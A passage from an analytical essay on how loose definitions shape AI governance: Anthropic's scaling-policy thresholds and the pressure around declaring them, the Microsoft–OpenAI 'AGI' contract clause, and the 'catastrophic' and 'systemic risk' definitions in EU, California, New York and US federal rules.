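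Security went less well. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on stopping theft of its models' weights, particularly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky suspects that the company neglected duller measures that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against technically skilled employees with authorised access.

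For ASL-4, he saw no plausible way to protect models against governments within about two years, except by halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect was similar. The urgency that had helped with ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement did not take effect soon.

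This also affected how the company judged its models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop. That would have greatly harmed the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done little to benefit anyone else. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure himself. People in his position rarely admit this, and his account is among the best evidence for the incentive explanation. But it concerns how people interpreted the thresholds more than why they wrote them loosely.

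Critics of the new policy argue that a pause would at least have alerted the world. Karnofsky replies that there may be a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot show that they are dangerous either, as has happened with biological weapons. A company that paused during that period would look alarmist, and some of its rivals would be delighted. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can specify them in advance.

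He also argues that policies which "look frustratingly vague" can have a large effect. Missing a public goal embarrasses the company, annoys its leaders, and comes up in the performance reviews of the people responsible. Those people may achieve more with an ambitious but achievable goal than with an impossible one.

One Roadmap goal offers some evidence for this. It was to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic finished in October 2026, almost three months early, although it had begun with only "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. More importantly, the goal was precise. It had a deadline, a comparison and a method of assessment, and lacked only a penalty. By Karnofsky's account, the vague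 goals for ASL-4 achieved very little. His evidence supports precise goals without penalties better than it supports loose wording.

### A model of when to declare

Karnofsky's argument about declaring a threshold crossed can be tested with a small model. The numbers are invented, purely as an illustration.

Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring this costs C, mostly in safeguards and delay. If the company stays silent about a real crossing, somebody exposes it with probability q, and exposure costs the company L in fines, lost customers and lost trust. The expected cost of silence is therefore p × q × L. A company that cares only about its own costs will declare when this is greater than C, which means when

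p > C / (qL)

Suppose C is 10 and L is 100. If the threshold is precise, outsiders might expose 80% of undeclared crossings, so the company declares once it thinks a crossing is more than 12.5% likely (10/80). If the wording is loose, outsiders might expose only 20%, because the company can usually argue that its model fell short of "dramatic" acceleration. The cutoff then rises to 50% (10/20). A company that thinks a crossing is one-third likely would declare only under the precise wording.

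Karnofsky is mostly worried about C. If declaring means a long pause, C might be 90. Even with precise wording, the cutoff is then 90/80, or more than 100%, so the company stays silent even when it is certain. If C is cut to 2, the cutoff is 10% even with the loose wording (2/20), which is lower than it was with precise wording and a C of 10. So a company can make its policy more honest by making it less demanding. But much of C came from the safeguards, and a declaration that leads to fewer safeguards is worth less to everyone else.

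The model omits the option of rewriting the rule. Suppose the company is 90% sure it has crossed the threshold, declaring the crossing would bring a loss of 90, and changing the policy would bring a loss of 30 from bad publicity. Under the precise wording, staying silent has an expected loss of 72 (0.9 × 0.8 × 100), so the company does best to rewrite the rule. Under the loose wording, staying silent has an expected loss of only 18, so the company can leave the text alone. Precise wording increases the pressure to change the definition because it makes a crossing harder to hide, so it works only if changing the definition would also be very damaging to the company.

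It also leaves out conscience. Some people at a company will want to declare a crossing because they think the public should know. L covers only the harm to the company, which could be a tiny part of the total harm from a catastrophe.

### Who thought the promise was binding

Rewriting a promise does more damage when people believed it was firm. Anthropic always reserved the right to amend its policy. In a 2023 announcement quoted in the forum thread *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, it wrote only that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause, but some of its staff described the commitment in firmer terms.

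*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 commentary by Mowshowitz, collects several examples of how Anthropic employees described the policy. When someone complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, company researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such objections "exceedingly lazy". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some said they were prepared to pause if they could not protect their models from government-backed hackers.

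Hubinger has since replied that he was describing where the policy drew its lines, not claiming that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks this exchange is a poor example but accepts the general charge. He says the early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". He also says that much of the first version and many staff statements gave a "much more ironclad" impression than was justified, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own.

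The dates make this look worse, because Thomas says staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Anthropic still repeated its "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models in the May 2025 edition, and outsiders could keep relying on it for another nine months. Thomas explains that nobody had ever settled how strong the commitment was, so there was no single moment when the company changed its mind.

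This is close to Eisenberg's idea of strategic ambiguity. People who worried about AI could read the policy as a promise to stop, while the company kept a text it could amend. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the stricter reading to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to promote voluntary policies when governments were readier to regulate. Thomas agrees that the policy played some part in recruitment. He disputes the point about regulation, arguing that the policy was meant to test rules that might become law, and that the test showed that exact thresholds set years ahead did not work well. None of this shows that anyone planned the ambiguity, but the company benefited from it.

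Few of these critics want the old policy back. Habryka considers it unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company responsible for making the promise. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to stop using the word "commitment" for things it only intends to do. Version 3.0 did make the policy less ambiguous in one respect, since Anthropic promised less and it was clearer what it was promising.

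Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the promise to pause and then relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much its own models added to the risk. They preferred that Anthropic admit its limits, and they considered the Roadmap and Risk Reports improvements, especially because the reports cover models the public cannot use.

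They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the added openness. Anthropic also continues to choose its own goals and judge its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest some easy commitments that it could have made regardless of its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain level of ability. Such promises need no new science and would hardly let a rival get ahead, so neither of Anthropic's main excuses explains why it didn't make them.

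### The declaration of November 2026

On 10 November, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the decision through successive versions of the prospectus for the company's sale of shares. In late October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

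Outside evaluators had come close to the same conclusion five days earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. The policy sets the threshold at a doubling in the rate of progress, and Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

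Karnofsky reads the old policy as requiring Anthropic to slow down or stop at its highest research threshold unless it could protect its models against governments. Under version 3.4, the company may continue, and would have to delay only if it had the required evidence about its competitors. It plans ambitious security research, more thorough tests of its models' behaviour, and a central record of all its important AI development work, which AI systems will search for signs of trouble.

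A company that declares a crossing soon after making declarations less burdensome is behaving as Karnofsky predicted. But two other things had changed. Investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of a prospectus, which raises the penalty for being caught, and METR had just seen much of the private evidence, which raises the chance of being caught. In the model, C had fallen while q and L had risen, and all three changes favour declaring.

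The declaration is hard for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not identify the future models, say how much acceleration it expected or give a date. Relying on forecasts is reasonable, because by the time a trend shows up in test results, the research behind it is already finished. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

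The consequences of meeting the automated-research threshold also depend on a definition. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, which is a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The day before the declaration, Anthropic stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it, but called this judgement uncertain. Anthropic may therefore have met the threshold as a company without having any model that triggers the review.

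## "AGI" in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which has invested about $13 billion in the company, used to limit Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what human minds can do. OpenAI therefore stood to gain by announcing AGI, whereas Anthropic mostly burdens itself when it announces that it has crossed one of its own thresholds. Microsoft and OpenAI both had a lot of money at stake and good reason to want to know what the term meant. Between 2019 and 2026 they tried a profit target, then a panel of experts, and finally removed the term from the contract.

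### A mission statement in a contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". That is adequate for a statement of purpose, but anyone applying it would need to decide whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and whether a system has to beat the average worker or the best one. Which work is economically valuable can also change. If AI makes translation nearly free, translation is no longer worth much, and beating human translators might count for less. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI used a different definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work.

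When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public during the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a short news item from the trial, the 36-page agreement used the charter's definition almost word for word but changed it to the singular "a highly autonomous system". This change could matter because a collection of specialised systems might meet the charter's definition even if no single system met the contract's.

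Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to fear a premature declaration. Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models and could have lost access to later ones. OpenAI would have gained control of its most valuable technology, and the clause gave it some leverage in negotiations even if it was never used. The clause also supported OpenAI's promise, as a nonprofit, to make AGI benefit everyone, because it kept an investor from acquiring rights to AGI.

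This looks like a poor bargain for Microsoft, since OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI and also decided whether to declare it. AGI probably seemed so remote in 2019 that the wording was not worth arguing over. The vagueness became a problem only as the models improved.

### A profit target

In December 2024 The Information, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, reported on an undisclosed agreement the companies had made in 2023. According to a summary of the report quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), under the agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to a definition much like the charter's,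 so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

Profit is a poor proxy for intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from a popular chatbot that shows advertisements, while a system that outperformed people at nearly every job might earn far less if rivals sold something similar and drove down the price.

Evidence from Musk's trial suggests that the figure in the reported AGI test may have been based on what early investors were owed. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Microsoft had a target return of $92 billion, about seven times its investment, and that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors their targets. Microsoft's target is close to the figure in the reported test, but it does not confirm that the test existed.

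Microsoft's target was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation. Four such increases would take it to about $191 billion (92 × 1.2⁴). If the AGI test followed the investors' targets, a system could have passed one year and failed the next without changing.

The test makes more sense as protection for an investor. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI was able to pay it what it was owed. Because OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, it lost the power to end the arrangement early. Somebody would still have had to judge whether a system had the "ability" to make that much money, and it is unclear who would have settled a dispute about that forecast.

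It is also unclear how much Microsoft still stood to lose. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Musk's lawyer pointed out in court that the 2023 agreement extended Microsoft's access to AGI. Yet in October 2025 the companies presented access to models built after AGI as something new. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the clause may have been narrower than its reputation suggests.

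### A panel of experts

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement also set out which rights and payments depended on the panel's decision. The companies replaced those terms six months later.

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
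| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including sole access to OpenAI's models for developers through its Azure cloud | Until AGI | Ended; new products normally appear on Azure first |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

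The panel protected Microsoft against a false declaration of AGI. Only OpenAI could start the process, but this mattered little to Microsoft, which had no reason to want a declaration. Microsoft also had less to lose from one than before, because it would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products. Because it owned about 27% of OpenAI, each dollar that OpenAI stopped paying it would have raised the value of its shares by about 27 cents, leaving a net loss of about 73 cents.

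TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* asked who would sit on the panel, who would choose them and how they would decide. The announcement answered none of these questions. Willison quotes a joint statement from February 2026 in which the companies said that the "contractual definition of AGI" had not changed. Outsiders still could not tell whether the panel would apply the charter's wording, the profit target or both. Machine learning experts would have had no special ability to forecast profits, and little special ability to decide what counts as "most economically valuable work".

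Other parts of the agreement were much more exact. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Dollars and computing power are easier to measure than intelligence, so this contrast is weak evidence of any motive. The companies could have explained how they would choose the panel without any new science, but they may not have agreed on a method yet.

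### Dates in place of a definition

The word "AGI" does not appear in the announcement that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause is dead, and Foley (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Two months earlier, the companies had said that the definition and the process were unchanged.

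OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by declaring AGI. In return, it got a cap on the total payments and permission to sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft lost its exclusive rights, but it no longer had to share revenue with OpenAI or worry that an AGI declaration would cut off its income from OpenAI.

The companies said they wanted more certainty, but they probably had other reasons as well for the change. Foley notes that OpenAI already had deals with Google and Amazon, and that Microsoft had suggested it might dispute the Amazon deal. OpenAI was also expected to sell shares to the public later that year, and a clause that could suddenly change its finances would have been awkward to explain to investors.

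Fixed dates settle the commercial question, but they don't serve the clause's original public purpose. In 2019 OpenAI excluded its most powerful systems from Microsoft's rights. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 whatever OpenAI builds in that time. The companies made the contract precise by no longer distinguishing AGI from other systems.

The court in Musk's case did not define AGI either. Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its mission, to which AGI is central, but The Information reported on the day of closing arguments that the concept had "eluded direct discussion". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that the case was not technical. She also stopped both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, because the jury had to decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

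OpenAI used the term more freely once no money depended on it. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, points out that the launch left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. The omission is odd because the charter defines AGI by economic work.

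The timing only loosely fits the incentive explanation. Astra was also OpenAI's most powerful model to date, so the contract was not the only thing that had changed. OpenAI also never declared AGI during the years when a declaration might have been worth billions. A doubtful declaration would probably have led to a lawsuit against the company that supplied much of its computing power, so the loose wording gave OpenAI less freedom than it seemed to.

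### A definition with a score

A much more precise definition was available when the companies announced their panel. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy et al., 2025), published that same month, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". It bases its tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

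Hendrycks and colleagues divided intelligence into ten abilities and weighted each at 10%. A system's AGI score is the sum of its results, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, with zero on four of the abilities. GPT-5, from 2025, did not reach 100% either.

The score depends on adding the ten results together. A system with half marks for every ability would score 50%, and so would a system with full marks for five and none for the rest, though the second might excel at mathematics and be unable to remember anything from the day before. Multiplying the results instead would give GPT-4 a score of zero, because it scored zero on at least one ability. Later that month, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposed another way to measure AGI.

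A later comparison of AGI definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), rates this approach highly for measurement, because it draws on a century of work on mental tests, and for saying exactly whom to compare the machine with. But it finds one ambiguity that could affect decisions, because Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the ability to act independently and do not say whether performing well when prompted is enough.

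The new definition was precise, but it described a different concept from the one in Microsoft and OpenAI's definition, which began with "highly autonomous". This would have been a serious problem for the two companies. A system might pass every cognitive test and still be unable to run a project by itself, and a system that failed the memory tests might still do most jobs well by keeping notes in a database.

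Researchers have since discussed and compared the definition, but Microsoft and OpenAI did not publicly adopt it. They kept their existing definition in February 2026 and dropped it in April. In September, Brockman was still calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

The paper does weaken one version of the immaturity explanation. Its 33 authors included Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, and Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, so people with very different views could agree on a precise definition. They also relied on existing psychology. But nobody had a good test for the charter's concept, and one would expect a poor proxy like the $100 billion target in that situation.

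But the companies might not have agreed on even a good test. OpenAI gained if AGI came early and Microsoft gained if it came late, so each had a reason to resist any definition that favoured the other. They were trying to divide money and rights, which required only a date.

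## "Catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk": definitions written into law

Legislators who regulate dangerous AI have to describe the danger, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI could take "AGI" out of their contract. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk". California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use "catastrophic risk". All three laws specify exactly which developers have to comply but are much less exact about how safe a model has to be.

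### Three definitions

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The risk must come from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it must be able to spread widely. It must also have a "significant impact" on the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because of "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, but it presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold.

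A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Signatories must assess four risks in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define measurable tiers of risk, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk "acceptable". They must justify that judgement to the Commission's AI Office, but the code sets no common maximum level of risk for all companies.

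*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without "meaningful" human oversight, or evading control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists exclusions such as risks from information that anyone can already find.

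Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a frontier model is one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which the legislation tracker BillTrack50 describes as those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out their own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

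New York's law ended up close to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators replaced much of the original text with California's and adopted its rules on which models the law covers. They kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* gives this deadline as 72 hours from when a developer knows, or reasonably believes, that an incident has happened.

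| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Developer's yearly revenue | No threshold | More than $500 million for most duties | More than $500 million for most duties |
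| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Words left open | "Significant", "reasonably foreseeable", "acceptable" | "Foreseeable", "material", "meaningful" | Same as California |
| Who first decides whether a model is safe enough | The developer | The developer | The developer |

### A number for the harm but not for its probability

California's definition sets a numerical threshold for the size of the harm but describes its probability only as "material". Suppose two models could each help somebody kill 60 people, and the chance of this happening within a year is 1 in 10 for one model and 1 in 100,000 for the other. Both harms exceed the threshold of 50 people. Most people would call the larger chance material, but the definition doesn't specify where between the two a risk stops being material. The European definition sets no numerical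 threshold for either size or probability.

The laws specify which companies they cover more precisely than what counts as safe. This difference is weak evidence of a motive, because coverage is easier to define. Accountants already calculate a company's revenue, but nobody can calculate the chance that a model will help cause a massacre. Legislators could still have chosen a tolerable probability, but they had the same reason as the companies to avoid publishing one. American nuclear law also began with an undefined standard, "adequate protection".

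The word "material" also matters less than it seems to. California and New York require a developer to write down how it deals with catastrophic risk and to follow that document. They don't forbid releasing a model above some level of risk, so the company decides how much risk to accept. The definition mainly determines which dangers the document has to discuss.

### Why the laws count computation

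Legislators care about what a model can do, but a developer learns this only after training the model, and even then often without much confidence. Training compute is easier to use as a legal threshold because a developer knows roughly how much it will need before training begins and can report the figure to a regulator. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, and the cost of compute keeps most small companies below the threshold.

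A common estimate for a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that this model has systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model at all.

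President Biden used the 10²⁶ threshold in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California and New York kept the threshold.

Compute goes out of date as a proxy because developers learn to produce the same abilities with less of it. If their methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to produce will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later (10²⁶ ÷ 27), which is below both the European and the American thresholds. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by giving it longer to work on each problem, without adding to its training compute. As chips get cheaper, more models cross the thresholds, including some that are well behind the leading models and perhaps no cause for concern.

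A threshold in dollars goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. According to MultiState, the RAISE Act originally covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in compute. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. If the price of computing halved, the same model would cost about $70 million and no longer be covered. The revenue threshold that replaced this one avoids the problem, but it exempts well-funded new companies with little revenue from most of the duties.

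*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, describes American limits on exporting powerful computers in the 1990s, which started at 195 million theoretical operations a second. Officials had to change the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. The review calls this kind of failure, in which a law's target drifts away from its purpose, "governance misspecification". Companies may also restructure their work to stay below a threshold. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites Sara Hooker's research on how training a model across many separate devices could get around compute limits.

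One alternative is to regulate companies rather than models. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would cover large frontier developers regardless of which models they build. It argues that people still disagree about what the risks are and how to measure them, so the most useful thing regulators can do for now is learn more. On this view, the terms are loose because the field is immature, but the law can still specify which companies must answer regulators' questions even if nobody can yet define a dangerous model.

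### What legislators gain from open words

Loose definitions helped the EU pass the AI Act. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most advanced models and wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. The compromise put a broad definition of systemic risk in the Act and left most of the details to a code that experts would write later. Governments that disagreed about the details could therefore vote for the same text, which is what Eisenberg meant by unified diversity.

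Legislators also wanted laws that would last. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new Act, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year. New York has given its financial regulator broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Kaplow's reasoning supports this flexibility.

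Loose wording in a statute gives American agencies less freedom than it used to. Under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024, a change discussed in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Judges in many countries also give legal terms their ordinary meaning, so *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that a court may not read "frontier AI" as an engineer would.

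### A definition that companies could not photograph

The US government gave itself much more discretion in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define the term. Officials had 60 days to define it using a classified test of a model's hacking abilities.

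Axios's *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reported that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national security risks, without clearly defining the capabilities or the risks. "State-of-the-art" is also relative, so a model that can break into banks may no longer qualify once a rival releases a better one, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

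Companies had commented on a draft of the Trump AI framework, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version. An industry source told Axios that the definition came down to the government telling developers "you know what I mean" (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). In October, Conner wrote in the legal publication Lawfare that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

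Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, and said that disclosure could gravely damage national security.

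There is good reason to think officials don't know how to define a covered model. Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, considers defining the term the hardest part of the order to carry out. A model that looks unremarkable in a test may become a powerful hacking tool when somebody connects it to other software and real networks. Reed Albergotti of Semafor thinks critics are wrong to suspect the government of hiding a definition, because it doesn't have one yet.

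Immaturity is a better explanation for a vague definition than for a secret one. Officials could have kept the tests classified and published a rough screen based on computing power or capabilities, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests, so that developers would at least know whether to expect a review. They could have copied California's numerical threshold. Publishing the details of a hacking test might help an enemy, but publishing the phrase "state-of-the-art" seems unlikely to.

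The government also gains from the arrangement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a developer can do little to challenge a decision that its model is covered, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard. The word "voluntary" also helps the government because the president, Just Security argues, could not lawfully have required companies to get permission without an existing or new statute. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

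Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had applied no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that OpenAI could hardly have ignored what had happened to Anthropic, so the system is voluntary in name only. The piece is advocacy by an opponent of the administration, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Nobody outside the government can show that officials kept the terms loose to have this power, but they did not use a more precise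 option that would have revealed little.

Large developers may gain as well. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that only a few companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that smaller laboratories fear the rules will favour models with government approval.

### What companies asked for

Many companies opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to avoid an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This standard was vague, so their opposition suggests that companies don't simply want vague laws. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the matter, and the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

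Anthropic's objections are the most useful here because they directly addressed vague duties. An early version of the bill would have let the state sue a company for failing to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic replied in July 2024 that nobody had established best practices yet, and that it had found many ambiguities in its own scaling policy when first applying the policy to a product. It wanted each company to decide what went into its safety plan. If a catastrophe happened, a court could then consider the plan's quality when judging whether the company had taken reasonable care.

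So Anthropic was asking to decide for itself in advance what "safe enough" meant, subject to later court review, rather than to have an exact rule replace a vague one. A vague duty is convenient for a company that can interpret it itself, but threatening if a regulator interprets it. This explains the lobbying better than a general preference for vagueness or precision.

SB 53 gave companies much of what Anthropic had asked for. It imposes no general duty of reasonable care, and each large developer writes its own framework. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the trade group TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it.

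New York followed a similar path. The original RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and legislators agreed to change it. Hochul had the power to demand precision, and legislators responded by removing the ban rather than working out which risks are unreasonable, much as Microsoft and OpenAI had removed "AGI". This fits the immaturity explanation, because nobody supplied a definition, but it also suited the developers whom the ban would have covered.

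In Europe, companies complained about uncertainty while asking for fewer obligations. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025, citing legal uncertainties and measures it said went beyond the Act. That month the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, partly because they found EU rules unclear and overlapping. Clearer rules would have addressed that complaint, but a pause would also have saved the companies money.

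The drafters made the code more specific over successive drafts. An early draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and a later one made this optional. The leading companies already tested for most of the four risks that remained compulsory. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, objected that model developers had received special access to the drafters. Developers also know the most about how to test models, so their access does not show whether they prevailed through influence or expertise.

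A company can also want a precise definition so that the same rules apply in every state. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt the rules of California, New York and Illinois and then override state law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Complying with one definition is cheaper than complying with three, and a federal override would keep another state from imposing a stricter one.

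### Safety research as a reason to wait

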